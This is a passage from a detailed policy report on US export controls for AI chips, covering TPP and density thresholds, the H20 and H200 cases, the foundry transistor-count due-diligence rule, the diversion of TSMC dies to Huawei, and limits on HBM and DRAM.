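The rule defines TPP as a total "aggregated over all processing units on the integrated circuit". For a package with several dies, the exporter calculates a TPP for each processing unit and adds them up, using the highest speed the manufacturer advertises. If a chip multiplies numbers of different bit lengths, the longer one counts, so multiplying 4-bit weights by 16-bit activations is a 16-bit operation.

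The formula adds the dies' TPP regardless of how well the dies work together. It treats dies joined by a slow link, as in Huawei's Ascend 910C, the same as dies joined by a fast one, as in Nvidia's Blackwell processors.

The area is more selective. It includes "all die area of logic dies" made on a process with non-planar transistors, which means roughly 16/14 nm and below. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for "Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items"* (2023) settles several cases that the definition leaves open. Together they give the following result:

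| Part of the package | Adds to TPP | Adds to area |
|---|---|---|
| Processor die, 16/14 nm or below | yes | yes, including cache |
| Processor die, 28 nm or above | yes | no |
| Input/output die, 16/14 nm or below | no | yes |
| Silicon interposer without transistors | no | no |
| HBM | no | no |
| Each layer in a stack of advanced logic | yes | yes |

The die's whole area counts even if the manufacturer has switched off most of it. This is how Nvidia's H20, designed for China after the October 2023 rule, stays within the limits. It uses the same 814 mm² die as the H100, but Nvidia reduced its 16-bit speed from 989 to 148 trillion operations per second. Its TPP is 148 × 16 = 2,368, just under 2,400, and its density is 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9, just under 3.2.

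### Padding a package with old silicon

Leaving planar dies out of the area count stops designers from lowering a package's density with cheap silicon. A 400 mm² processor die with a TPP of 2,390 has a density of just under 6, so it needs a licence. If every die counted, the designer could add 350 mm² of 28 nm silicon that does nothing. The density would fall to just under 3.2, and the package would need neither a licence nor a notification. At an assumed price of $3,000 per 28 nm wafer, the extra silicon would cost about $15.

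A designer could get around the exclusion by padding a package with 14 nm dies, which count because they are non-planar. At an assumed $5,000 per wafer, the same area of 14 nm silicon would cost about $25. BIS might object to a die with no function, but an input/output die clearly has one. Padding is limited mainly by the TPP threshold of 4,800, above which density no longer matters. Raising TPP from the H20's level to just under 4,800 without having to notify BIS would take 3,000 mm² of non-planar dies in one package. That is more than SJ Semiconductor's largest mass-produced interposer could hold, though TSMC can make packages that large.

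A package made entirely of planar dies has a counted area of zero, so its performance density is undefined. The rule doesn't address this case. The most natural reading is that such a package cannot meet a density threshold, so only the TPP limit of 4,800 applies. This would be a small gap. Nvidia's last large 28 nm processors had about 13 million transistors per square millimetre, half as many as the V100. With matrix units as good as the V100's and the same clock speed, a 28 nm package would need about 3,800 mm² of silicon to reach 4,800.

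Mixing old and new dies can instead make an unrestricted package need a licence. Suppose a package of 28 nm processor dies has a TPP of 2,000. On the reading above, it is unrestricted. If the designer adds a 50 mm² input/output die made at 14 nm, the rule divides the whole TPP by that die's area alone. The performance density becomes 40, and the package needs a licence although it computes no faster. The designer could avoid this by making the input/output die on a planar process too.

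### Stacked dies

When logic is stacked on logic, BIS counts the area of every layer, so two identical layers have the same density whether they lie side by side or on top of each other. For the transistor density of its folded phone chips, Huawei divides the number of transistors by the chip's footprint, so stacking raises its figure.

Counting the area of every layer makes the limit looser for stacks than counting only the footprint would. If two stacked 400 mm² dies each have a TPP of 1,150, the stack's TPP is 2,300. Dividing by their combined 800 mm² gives a performance density of 2.9, below the notification threshold. Dividing by the 400 mm² footprint would give 5.75, above it. But counting only the footprint would penalize designers for stacking dies that could be sold freely side by side.

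Memory bonded to the processor, as in Dongfang Suanxin's DF1000, does not add to the area. If advanced logic is stacked on 28 nm logic, both layers add to TPP, but only the advanced layer adds to the area.

### One package or two?

The same dies can fall into different categories depending on how the manufacturer packages them:

| Product | TPP | Counted area | Density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
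| H100 | 15,824 | 814 mm² | 19.4 | licence |
| V100 | 2,000 | 815 mm² | 2.5 | none |
| H20 | 2,368 | 814 mm² | 2.9 | none |
| Two H20 dies, one package | 4,736 | 1,628 mm² | 2.9 | notify BIS first |
| Three H20 dies, one package | 7,104 | 2,442 mm² | 2.9 | licence |
| Two H20s, separate packages | 2,368 each | 814 mm² each | 2.9 | none |

The last column applies only the October 2023 thresholds, not the separate restriction the United States placed on the H20 in 2025.

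Adding identical dies to a package does not change its performance density, because TPP and area grow in proportion. A density limit therefore cannot stop a manufacturer from combining slow dies in one package, but a TPP limit can, because the TPP of all the dies is added together. Two H20 dies in one package have a combined TPP just below the 4,800 limit, and three are well above it.

Whether two separate packages on the same circuit board count together is disputed. CSET says they do, because US rules define an integrated circuit broadly enough to include several packages bonded to one board. On that reading, two H20s on a board would have a combined TPP of 4,736 and require notification.

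The Bureau of Industry and Security, however, said in reply to a public comment that the controls on chips and computers depend on "the performance of a single chip". The entry for computers likewise covers a computer if any one of the chips inside exceeds the limits. Nvidia's sales also fit this reading better, since it openly sold boards in China with eight H20s each, whose combined TPP would be almost 19,000.

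If each package counts separately, a seller has good reason to put dies in separate packages. How much performance this loses depends on the speed of the links between packages, which BIS stopped limiting in 2023. Nvidia gave the H20 the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice that of the H800. Two H20s can therefore exchange data faster than the two dies inside a Huawei 910C package, whose link carries 540 gigabytes per second.

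### A compliant chip can beat a restricted one

TPP and density don't account for memory, and the H20's memory delivers 4 terabytes per second, compared with 3.35 for the original H100. When a model with 16-bit weights generates text for a few users, memory bandwidth limits both chips, so the H20 can be about 19% faster. When more than about 44 users share each reading of the weights, the H100 is faster because the H20's arithmetic is slower. In prefill, the H100 is up to 6.7 times as fast.

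Ning and Wentzlaff (2025), in *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions*, identified which chip features the US rules limit, then modelled how well many compliant designs would run large language models. The best compliant designs were 4% faster than a restricted chip in prefill and 27% faster in decode.

The two results differ as expected under the rules, because prefill depends mainly on arithmetic speed, which TPP limits directly, while decode depends more on memory, which the thresholds do not limit. The results cover running models and provide little evidence about training, which was BIS's main concern in 2023. The modelled designs also avoid problems that a real product would face, such as the cost of a new chip and the supply of fast memory.

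Ning and Wentzlaff propose adding limits on a chip's architecture to the limit on its theoretical speed (TPP). Two chips with the same TPP can perform very differently on the same task, so a limit on TPP alone will either restrict harmless chips if it is low or miss useful ones if it is high. When they combined TPP with architectural limits, the range of performance among chips that met the same limits was up to 42.4 times narrower.

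They also want to use architecture to separate gaming chips from data-centre chips. A regulator could specify features that leave a chip good at graphics but poor at AI, without having to judge how a company markets it. This would deal with the RTX 4090D better than the present test does. However, each new limit gives designers another number to work around, and a limit based on how language models run today could become outdated if developers find a way to use less memory bandwidth.

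### The April 2025 restriction on the H20

The US government acted on memory bandwidth without changing the published thresholds. According to a securities filing by Nvidia, the government told the company on 9 April 2025 that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was concerned that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. AMD's MI308, also designed for China, needed a licence too.

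BIS can impose such a requirement by notifying a company directly. This is much faster than writing a rule, but other companies cannot look up the limit. It also meant that Nvidia could not rely on the published thresholds to know what it could sell. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use.

The US government changed its position within months. Nvidia said in July 2025 that officials had assured it of H20 licences, and in August it agreed to give the government 15% of its H20 revenue from China. Chinese authorities then discouraged companies from buying the chip.

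The H20 also explains the 23.6-fold gap that Del Sozzo and colleagues found between Nvidia's B300 and the best chip Nvidia could export. That gap corresponds to the B300's TPP divided by the H20's. The gap is much smaller for generating text, where memory matters more, because the B300's memory bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second is only twice the H20's.

### The January 2026 limits

The January 2026 rule was the first to publish a limit on the memory bandwidth of a packaged AI processor. It left the thresholds for needing a licence unchanged. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must stay below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 gigabytes per second:

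| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Below both limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 2,368 | 4,000 | yes |
| H200 | 15,824 | 4,800 | yes |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 | yes |
| One Blackwell die (half a B200) | about 18,000 | 4,000 | yes |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 8,000 | no |

The limits apply to the total processing performance (TPP) and total memory bandwidth of the whole package, so joining two H200 processor dies with their memory would exceed both. The limits appear to be based on the MI325X, which is only just below the TPP limit.

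A manufacturer could also get below the limits by putting one die in the package instead of two. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Nvidia was developing a chip for China, the B30A, with a single Blackwell die. The new policy has no density limit that would exclude the B30A. But the policy covers only chips already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule, and its cap of half a product's US shipments would be zero for a chip sold only in China. These conditions prevent Nvidia from designing another chip for China around the published limits, as it did with the H20.

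The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined memory bandwidth to include both HBM inside the package and ordinary memory outside it, so moving memory from the package to the circuit board does not exclude it. If the processor reaches memory through a network link, the exporter may count that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth" instead. The rule sets no maximum for interconnect bandwidth, which could give designers some flexibility. The exporter still has to report it, along with the amount of memory in the package and the peak power, and BIS can refuse an application if it considers the links too fast.

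Interconnect bandwidth leaves out connections between chips in the same package, so, like TPP, it doesn't measure how well two dies work together as one chip.

### Industry's objections

Many early complaints to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were about how the 2022 rule measured performance. Companies said it counted "operations" without defining them, which made a chip's score hard to calculate. BIS agreed and introduced the current TPP formula. Makers of programmable chips had a harder problem, because their chips' speed depends on how the customer configures them. BIS considered writing a practical guide but decided to simplify the calculation for everyone instead.

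Some critics warned that only a small group of specialists could understand the rules, so cautious companies would stop legitimate sales. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) denied that the rules were so hard to understand, but simplified some provisions. Adding performance density to the rules created a new difficulty, because calculating it requires the die size, which companies do not always publish. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 100 chips and could not calculate the density of some. An exporter that did not design or make the chip may not know its density either. BIS answered that such an exporter can authorise BIS to ask the designer or manufacturer, and that the bureau will usually have the figure already. It declined to publish a list of eligible chips because its decision also depends on the buyer, the use and the quantity.

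Companies also objected that a single controlled chip makes the whole computer containing it subject to export controls. They asked for an exemption where the chip was not included to evade the rules. BIS refused because buyers could then obtain restricted chips by ordering them inside larger products. It confirmed that the entry covers general-purpose computers but not specialised equipment such as DNA sequencers.

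The commercial objection is more serious. American companies invest part of their Chinese revenue in research, and if they cannot sell to China, Chinese suppliers will take their place. In 2023, BIS replied that it had aimed the controls at products China needed and could not make itself, and that it would adjust them if this changed. By 2026, the government had moved closer to the industry's position. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler said H200 sales under controlled conditions would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", as quoted in ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*.

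Chinese companies can now make packages far above the 2023 limits. The Ascend 950 and the DF1000 both have a TPP of at least 8,000, more than three times the H20's. A limit of 2,400 no longer keeps China from having chips that fast, but it can still reduce how many it has, because Huawei's output this year is only about 4% of Nvidia's in computing power. Even imported chips slower than Huawei's would add to China's total, especially if they came with the fast memory that Chinese manufacturers lack.

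## How does the United States check dies before they are packaged?

Foundries often ship dies that another company packages, and until 2025 they relied mainly on the customer to tell them whether the finished product would exceed the US performance limits. In October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave them one numerical warning sign, which required a foundry to investigate before shipping if the product would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory (HBM). In January 2025, BIS concluded that some chips with fewer transistors also exceeded the limits, and that foundries had no guidance for such orders.

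By then, TSMC had already made millions of dies that ended up at Huawei.

### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020, after the United States extended its export rules to chips that foreign foundries make for the company. In October 2024, the analysis firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend accelerator and found a processor die made by TSMC. The die matched one that TSMC was making for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. TSMC suspended deliveries to Sophgo and informed the US government. Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei.

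CSIS reported in March 2025 that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies and that Huawei had them. Lennart Heim, then a researcher at RAND, estimated nearly 3 million. An Ascend 910C uses two dies, so if 80% of packages survived assembly, 2 to 3 million dies would yield 0.8 to 1.2 million packages, or roughly 650,000 to 970,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total 2026 production will be 880,000.

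Patel and colleagues valued the wafers at about $500 million. Reuters reported in April 2025 that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, because US law allows fines of up to twice the value of an illegal transaction. BIS had not announced a penalty at that time.

The 2023 warning sign might not have covered this die. Nvidia's A100, which TSMC also makes at 7 nm, has about 66 million transistors per square millimetre. At that density, Huawei's die, which measures about 665 mm², would have about 44 billion transistors. But the 910C has two of these dies and a TPP of 12,800, so each die has a TPP of 6,400, well above the limit of 4,800.

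The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first dealt with the problem through individual orders. Reuters reported in November 2024 that the Commerce Department had told TSMC to stop shipping certain advanced AI chips to Chinese customers. In January 2025, BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List and issued a general rule for all foundries and packagers. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors to Enhance Foundry Due Diligence* (2025) announced both measures without mentioning TSMC or Huawei.

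### Why BIS counts transistors

The January 2025 rule relies on the process node and the number of transistors. The foundry knows the node and the area of each die because it makes the dies, and the packager knows how many go into the package. Together, they can work out a transistor count without trusting the customer.

A customer can misstate performance much more easily. TPP depends on clock speed, number formats and which blocks the designer later switches off. A foundry can't reliably determine these from a design file.

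The drawback of a transistor count is that it doesn't measure what the transistors do, so a laptop processor with 31 billion transistors is over the limit while a small AI accelerator can be under it.

### From a die to a licence

The rule applies to foundries and OSAT companies. A distributor that resells a finished chip still classifies it by its actual performance. The foundry or OSAT company goes through these steps:

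1. **Check the process.** If the die is logic made at 16/14 nm or below, or has non-planar transistors, the company must presume that it is a data-centre chip above the licence limits. A planar 28 nm die falls outside the presumption.
2. **Check the designer.** If BIS has approved the designer, or the designer counts as "authorised", a data sheet or other statement from the designer that the chip's TPP and performance density are below the limits is enough.
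3. **Check the packager.** For other designers, the foundry can attest that the final package has few enough transistors, provided it does the packaging itself outside Macau, China and the other countries under a US arms embargo. If another company does the packaging, it must be an approved OSAT company and make the attestation.
4. **Get a licence.** If none of this removes the presumption, the company needs a licence wherever a controlled data-centre chip would need one.

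A statement from any other customer or end user does not count. Since November 2026, the third step has also been closed to designers from certain countries.

BIS defines the 16/14 nm node by reference to a 2016 industry roadmap, so a foundry can't avoid the rule by renaming its process. The test for non-planar transistors also covers some older technology, such as Intel's 22 nm process, which used fins.

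### Approved and authorised companies

BIS initially approved 33 designers, including Nvidia, AMD, Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, Boeing and the payments company Block. It also approved 24 OSAT companies, including TSMC and Samsung, which also package chips. To join either list, a company must give BIS details of its ownership, business and chips, and agree to inspections by US officials. BIS and other agencies then examine its compliance record and how well it could prevent diversion.

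Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot become approved packagers. BIS argues that they could come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information. So Chinese packagers such as Tongfu cannot attest to a transistor count. Tongfu can still package AMD's processors because AMD is an approved designer and, under the rule, BIS accepts AMD's statement whoever does the packaging.

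The authorised category gives other designers in friendly countries time to seek approval. A designer qualifies if it is headquartered in Taiwan or in one of the partner countries on two BIS lists, and neither it nor any ultimate parent is located in China. It must also agree to supply information that the foundry passes on to BIS.

Every quarter, the foundry reports which controlled or presumed-controlled chips it has sold to each authorised designer, and how many. It also submits a form with 21 yes-or-no questions about the customer, such as whether the order is out of proportion to the company's size or whether the company is paying more than the market price. If the foundry answers yes to a question and can't explain why, it must investigate further before going ahead.

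### What the limits say

The limits depend on the shipment date and whether the package contains HBM. The table gives them in billions of transistors, following the text that the Bureau of Industry and Security reprinted in February 2025. The transistor count must be below the number shown.

| Shipment completed in | With HBM | Without HBM |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 or 2026 | 30 | 30 |
| 2027 | 30 | 35 |
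| 2028 | 30 | 30, read literally |
| 2029 or later | 30 | 40 |

The rule's text raises the limit to 35 billion transistors only for shipments completed "in 2027" and does not raise it for 2028, though summaries often give the higher limits as 35 billion "from 2027" and 40 billion "from 2029". BIS probably meant the 35 billion limit to last for two years, since it is hard to see why it would lower the limit for one year. A cautious foundry would still want BIS to confirm this.

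The limit of 30 billion transistors applies to packages with or without HBM. The only effect of leaving out HBM is to qualify a package for the higher limits in later years. But the Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chipmakers, described the rule as aimed at chips that have more than 30 billion transistors and are packaged with HBM. The association also wrote that the foundry must be outside China, whereas the rule's text refers to where the foundry packages the chip.

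The February 2025 document left the limits unchanged and corrected a table that BIS had published in January. The table had applied the worldwide licence requirement to everything in entry 3A090 except the most powerful chips, the reverse of what BIS intended.

Another apparent error remained in a paragraph that requires foundries to presume a chip is controlled if its transistor count is *below* 30 billion, which contradicts the rest of the rule. BIS's January explanation of the rule uses "exceeding" instead, which is the only reading that makes sense.

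### Counting the transistors in a package

The rule calls its measure the aggregated approximated transistor count. For each logic die made at 16/14 nm or below, or with non-planar transistors, the company multiplies the area by the number of transistors that the process can fit on a square millimetre. It then adds up the dies:

count = (density × area of die 1) + (density × area of die 2) + …

BIS does not publish a table of densities, so the next table uses common industry estimates for TSMC's processes. It shows the total die area at which a package reaches each limit.

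| Process | Transistors per mm² | 30 billion | 35 billion | 40 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16/14 nm | 29 million | 1,034 mm² | 1,207 mm² | 1,379 mm² |
| 7 nm | 91 million | 330 mm² | 385 mm² | 440 mm² |
| 5 nm | 138 million | 217 mm² | 254 mm² | 290 mm² |

The largest die a lithography machine can print, about 850 mm², would have about 25 billion transistors at 14 nm, so a 14 nm package needs at least two large dies to exceed the 30 billion limit. At 5 nm, a single die about a quarter the size of the H100's is enough to reach it. The TSMC die that reached Huawei would have a count of 665 mm² × 91 million transistors per mm², or about 61 billion, twice the limit. Under the 2025 rule, TSMC would have had to presume the die was a controlled chip, whatever Sophgo said about it.

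Multiplying density by area overestimates the number of transistors on a die, because designers don't fill every available place with one. This method gives 112 billion for the H100, which has 80 billion. BIS therefore allows companies to estimate the number from the design file in borderline cases. At the H100's real density, a 5 nm die reaches 30 billion transistors at about 305 mm², rather than the 217 mm² given by multiplying density by area.

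The die size at which a chip reaches the 30-billion-transistor limit also depends on which density figure is used. Huawei puts the density of SMIC's N+3 process at 155 million transistors per square millimetre, while SemiAnalysis estimates 113 million. If a foundry outside China offered the same process, its customers' dies would reach the limit at 194 mm² using Huawei's figure and 265 mm² using SemiAnalysis's.

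Planar dies add nothing to the transistor count. A package with a 200 mm² processor die at 5 nm and a 600 mm² supporting die at 28 nm has a count of 27.6 billion, all from the processor die. Ordinary memory dies don't count either, because they are not logic. It is less clear whether the base die of an HBM4 stack counts. SK Hynix has TSMC make its base dies on a 12 nm-class process, so they would count if BIS regards them as logic. If each is 120 mm², eight of them would add about 28 billion, nearly the whole allowance.

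In a stack, every layer of advanced logic counts in full. Huawei's folded Kirin 9050 Pro has two dies of about 121 mm² each, apparently one made on N+3 and one on the older N+2:

- N+3 die: 121 × 113 million ≈ 13.7 billion
- N+2 die: 121 × 93 million ≈ 11.3 billion
- Total: about 25 billion

The chip would therefore be under the limit if the rule applied to it.

### A small AI chip can pass

A low transistor count does not always mean low performance. The table shows the area at which each of three Nvidia chip designs, if scaled, would have 30 billion transistors. A slightly smaller version of each would pass the transistor test.

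| Design | Area | TPP | Performance density | Requirement for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 (12 nm) | 1,034 mm² | 2,540 | 2.5 | notify BIS first |
| A100 (7 nm) | 330 mm² | 1,990 | 6.0 | licence |
| H100 (5 nm) | 217 mm² | 4,220 | 19.4 | licence |

The transistor test is fairly strict at 14 nm, but at 5 nm it lets through chips that need a licence under the performance limits. For example, if the H100 were divided into four dies, each would need a licence because of its performance density. Each would still pass the transistor test, even with HBM, because its count would be 28 billion transistors.

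Passing the test removes only the presumption. A chip that exceeds the performance limits still needs a licence, and a foundry that knows the chip exceeds them can't ignore it. Otherwise, the foundry would again depend largely on what its customer says. The Bureau of Industry and Security considered it "very unlikely" that a package under the limit would be an advanced AI chip. That is reasonable for the average order, since most chips of this size go into phones, laptops and network equipment, but it is less reassuring when a customer sets out to design a small accelerator.

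The rule is better at preventing someone from combining such dies later. An approved packager has to count the transistors on every advanced logic die in the final package, so four of these dies in one package would total 112 billion.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association asked BIS to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be useful for training AI. It was willing to exclude from the exemption chips with HBM or an equivalent capability, such as fast links between dies. The performance limits support this request if companies calculate the transistor count from die area. At 5 nm, 10 billion transistors correspond to 72 mm², and an H100 design of that size would have a TPP of about 1,400, too low for any control under entry 3A090. If companies count transistors from the design file, the same design reaches 10 billion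 at about 102 mm² and a TPP of almost 2,000, which requires a licence. An exemption would therefore have to specify the counting method.

It also objected to the timing of the attestation. When the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs the packager's attestation before it can ship the wafers. The final package does not exist yet, so the packager has to attest to the planned design. This weakens the rule's main advantage, which is that it relies on things companies can check. An approved packager still risks losing its place on the list if it attests to a plan and then builds something else.

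The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes and each receives a few hundred dies. Failing that, it wanted an exemption for up to 600 loose dies or 10 wafers per customer in each production run. Ten wafers of H100-sized dies would also yield about 600 dies. That is less than 0.1% of Huawei's estimated output this year, but a customer could place repeated orders unless BIS also set an annual limit. The case for exempting a foundry's own test chips is stronger because they return to the foundry after packaging.

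Designers also add "dummy" transistors, which do no computing but help the factory produce an even surface. The association wanted BIS to leave them out of the count. They don't affect the result when a company calculates the count by multiplying density by area. When a company counts from the design file, the rule includes "both active and passive" transistors, which may cover dummies.

The association also wanted subsidiaries, including packaging plants in China, to share their parent's approved status. It argued that only companies that assemble packages should attest to the count, because a company that only tests chips can't verify it. BIS's original list includes several firms known mainly for testing, such as Taiwan's Ardentec.

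### The April 2026 deadline

Under the original rule, a designer would also have had to apply for approved status to count as authorised after 13 April 2026. Its authorised status would then have ended 180 days after it applied.

Six days before the deadline, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) postponed it to 31 December 2026 to give companies more time to apply and itself more time to process the applications (*Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline*, 2026). BIS changed nothing else in the rule and expected the extension to add about 20 approved designers. As of early December, designers that meet the original conditions are therefore still authorised even if they have not applied.

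How long applicants keep their authorised status next year depends on how the rule is read. ArentFox Schiff reads the original rule as requiring an application within the past 180 days. Under that reading, a designer that applied in May 2026 and is still waiting would lose its status on 1 January 2027, while one that applies on 31 December would keep it until 29 June 2027. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote more loosely that applicants may count as authorised for 180 days after the deadline, which would treat both companies alike.

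A German or Taiwanese designer that loses the status can still use a foundry's or packager's attestation for chips below the transistor limit. The change matters most to companies whose chips exceed that limit, because they have no other way to avoid the presumption.

### Is the rule enforced?

The foundry rule has applied since 31 January 2025, and BIS has since tightened it and extended its deadlines. BIS expected the rule to lead to about 375 more licence applications a year. Licence decisions and the foundries' quarterly reports are confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell how strictly BIS enforces the rule or how many orders it has stopped.

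For much of this period, it was also unclear how far the licence requirement reached. In February 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that any die covered by the presumption needed a licence worldwide. According to the bureau's guidance (2026), this worldwide requirement came from the AI Diffusion Rule, which it never enforced. The older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies still applied. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend To D:5 And Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) says the decision not to enforce covered only destination-based controls on transactions that did not involve such companies.

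A foundry shipping to a Malaysian customer with no known Chinese parent may therefore have faced little risk even if it could not overcome the presumption. This was a serious weakness because BIS wrote the rule partly to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries and shell companies in other countries. The November 2026 rule has largely closed this gap in Malaysia and four other countries.

### What changed in November 2026

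The November rule also closed the transistor-count route to many designers. According to 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, neither a foundry's nor an approved packager's attestation now removes the presumption if the designer is located, or has its ultimate parent, in one of these places:

- China, Russia and other countries in three groups that BIS treats as a concern
- Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil

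These designers can now avoid the presumption only if they have approved or authorised status. The aim has been described as preventing Chinese-owned companies in South-East Asia from ordering AI chips that stay just below the transistor limit. The small H100-style dies in the earlier example show why BIS might worry about this.

Chinese designers are in the most difficult position because they can't obtain either status, unless BIS has also relaxed its eligibility rules. A start-up in Singapore without Chinese owners could at least apply for approval. If a Chinese company without either status designed a 12 nm car chip with 2 billion transistors, a foundry would have to treat it as a controlled data-centre chip. BIS can still grant a licence, but an exemption for chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors would avoid the need for one.

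The change also affects foundries and packagers in other countries. 이 reports concern in South Korea about Samsung's foundry business and the country's packaging companies, because small designers without approved status were the main users of the transistor-count route. Six of the 24 approved OSAT companies are South Korean.

*美国新规收紧中国芯片企业海外代工渠道 影响何如？* (顾, 2026) reports that several Chinese AI chip designers were still using Samsung's and TSMC's supply chains before the rule. It predicts that the rule will hurt Chinese AI model developers but benefit Chinese chipmakers, foundries and equipment suppliers. If these designers move their orders to SMIC and have the chips packaged in China, no company in the supply chain will have much reason to do BIS's checks. The designers would also have to compete with Huawei for SMIC's advanced wafers.

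## What can the United States do about packages made entirely in China?

US performance limits have little effect on a package if SMIC makes the dies, CXMT makes the memory, SJ Semiconductor joins them and a Chinese data centre buys the result. Even where US law formally covers such a package, nobody in the supply chain has much reason to apply for a licence. The United States can still try to keep the necessary memory, machines, software and know-how out of China, and it can discourage people in other countries from using the finished chips.

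These measures work best where a few foreign companies supply something that Chinese firms cannot yet make well. HBM fits that description better than most other parts of a package.

### Memory from abroad

According to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, the first two rounds of controls, in 2022 and 2023, did not restrict high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for China as a whole, so Chinese firms could still buy huge quantities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) changed this in December 2024 by requiring a licence to send China memory that delivers more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre it occupies. BIS refuses applications from Chinese-owned companies by default, and the rule can also cover stacks made in South Korea.

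The areas below are approximate:

| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Area | GB/s per mm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDDR6 chip for graphics cards | 64 | 168 mm² | 0.4 |
| HBM2 stack in Nvidia's V100 | 225 | 92 mm² | 2.4 |
| HBM3 stack in Nvidia's H100 | 670 | 120 mm² | 5.6 |

BIS limited bandwidth per unit of area because a limit on bandwidth alone would have let buyers use a larger number of smaller stacks. It said every HBM stack then in production exceeded the limit. The limit also covers custom memory, even if it does not follow the industry's HBM standard.

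The limit does not apply to memory already packaged with a processor if the package's main function is processing. BIS instead judges the whole package by its TPP and performance density. That makes sense for an Nvidia accelerator, but a supplier could avoid the limit by attaching HBM to a cheap 16 nm die if the buyer then removes the memory.

BIS could close this route by capping a package's ratio of memory bandwidth to computing power. The H20 has 1.7 gigabytes per second for each point of TPP, and the H200 has 0.3. A decoy with two HBM3 stacks and a TPP of 50 would have 27. A cap of 5 would cover the decoy but neither Nvidia chip. Some network processors and programmable chips also combine HBM with little arithmetic, so they would need an exemption.

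HBM is easier to monitor than most chips because only three large companies make it outside China: SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. BIS already has rules for tracking a small part of the trade. Companies from the United States and certain allied countries may send HBM with a bandwidth density below 3.3 gigabytes per second per square millimetre to China for packaging without a licence. That covers the V100's memory but not the H100's. The chip's designer must buy the memory directly, distributors may not take part, and the memory must go straight to the packaging site. If the site is not owned by a company from the United States or an eligible partner country, the finished packages must come back to the exporter, who counts the stacks inside. A discrepancy of more than 1% stops further shipments until the exporter resolves it.

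One per cent of a million stacks is 10,000, far fewer than the 13 million that Chinese firms bought before the controls took effect. Extending the system to newer HBM worldwide would make it harder for distributors to divert stacks. Manufacturers would probably lose few sales, since HBM is scarce and they have other customers.

A larger gap is the memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR, which Epoch AI thinks is closer to ordinary phone memory than to HBM. Epoch estimates that the 950PR will account for about 43% of the computing power Huawei produces this year. Phone memory falls far below the limit, and lowering the limit enough to cover it would disrupt trade in phones and laptops. CXMT also makes this kind of memory, so Huawei would still have a Chinese supplier.

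### Memory made in China

The HBM limit does nothing about stacks that CXMT makes itself. To slow these, BIS restricts what goes into Chinese plants that produce "advanced-node" DRAM, the memory from which HBM is built. The Bureau of Industry and Security set the current definition in January 2025. A DRAM chip is advanced if it meets any one of these tests:

- Each memory cell measures less than 0.0026 square micrometres.
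- The chip stores more than 0.20 gigabits per square millimetre.
- Each die has more than 3,000 through-silicon vias.

The first two tests replaced thresholds of 0.0019 square micrometres and 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre, which BIS had published six weeks earlier. BIS had taken those figures from an industry roadmap's description of 18 nm memory, then found that real 18 nm memory was less dense than the roadmap's theoretical model. For example, a 16-gigabit CXMT die sold around that time measured about 67 mm², which gives 16 ÷ 67 = 0.24 gigabits per square millimetre. The January density test covers that die, but the December test would not have.

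For a stack, the density test divides the total capacity of all the layers by the footprint. Eight 16-gigabit dies stacked on 120 mm² reach 1.07 gigabits per square millimetre, five times the limit, so a manufacturer cannot avoid the limit by stacking older memory. Even the memory in Alibaba's bonded chip of 2022, at about 0.06 gigabits per square millimetre, would exceed it if stacked four layers high. The via test is probably meant to identify an HBM die before anyone stacks it. Without it, a company could make the wafers in one plant, stack them in another and argue that the first plant produced nothing advanced.

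An outside laboratory can check a chip against all three tests by buying one and cutting it open. Identifying the plant that made the chip is harder, and the controls apply plant by plant.

If a plant makes advanced DRAM or logic, suppliers need a licence to send it goods covered by US export rules when they know it will use them in production, and Americans need permission to support the work. BIS also has two controls on foreign-made tools. The narrower one, which covers certain advanced tools, took effect for all of China in December 2024. The broader one applied only to named companies until the January rule extended it to every plant in China that makes advanced DRAM or logic. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* says the first sixteen companies named included factories connected to Huawei, SMIC subsidiaries and the memory maker XMC, which is developing HBM. It says dealing with the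 sixteen immediately became a liability for multinational firms.

These measures have not stopped CXMT from expanding, but they may help explain why so little of its HBM meets specifications. CXMT may have enough machines to expand but lack the best ones for finding out why its stacks fail.

### Tools for joining and stacking dies

The controls on packaging tools are uneven. They are strict for making vertical connections and loose for most other steps:

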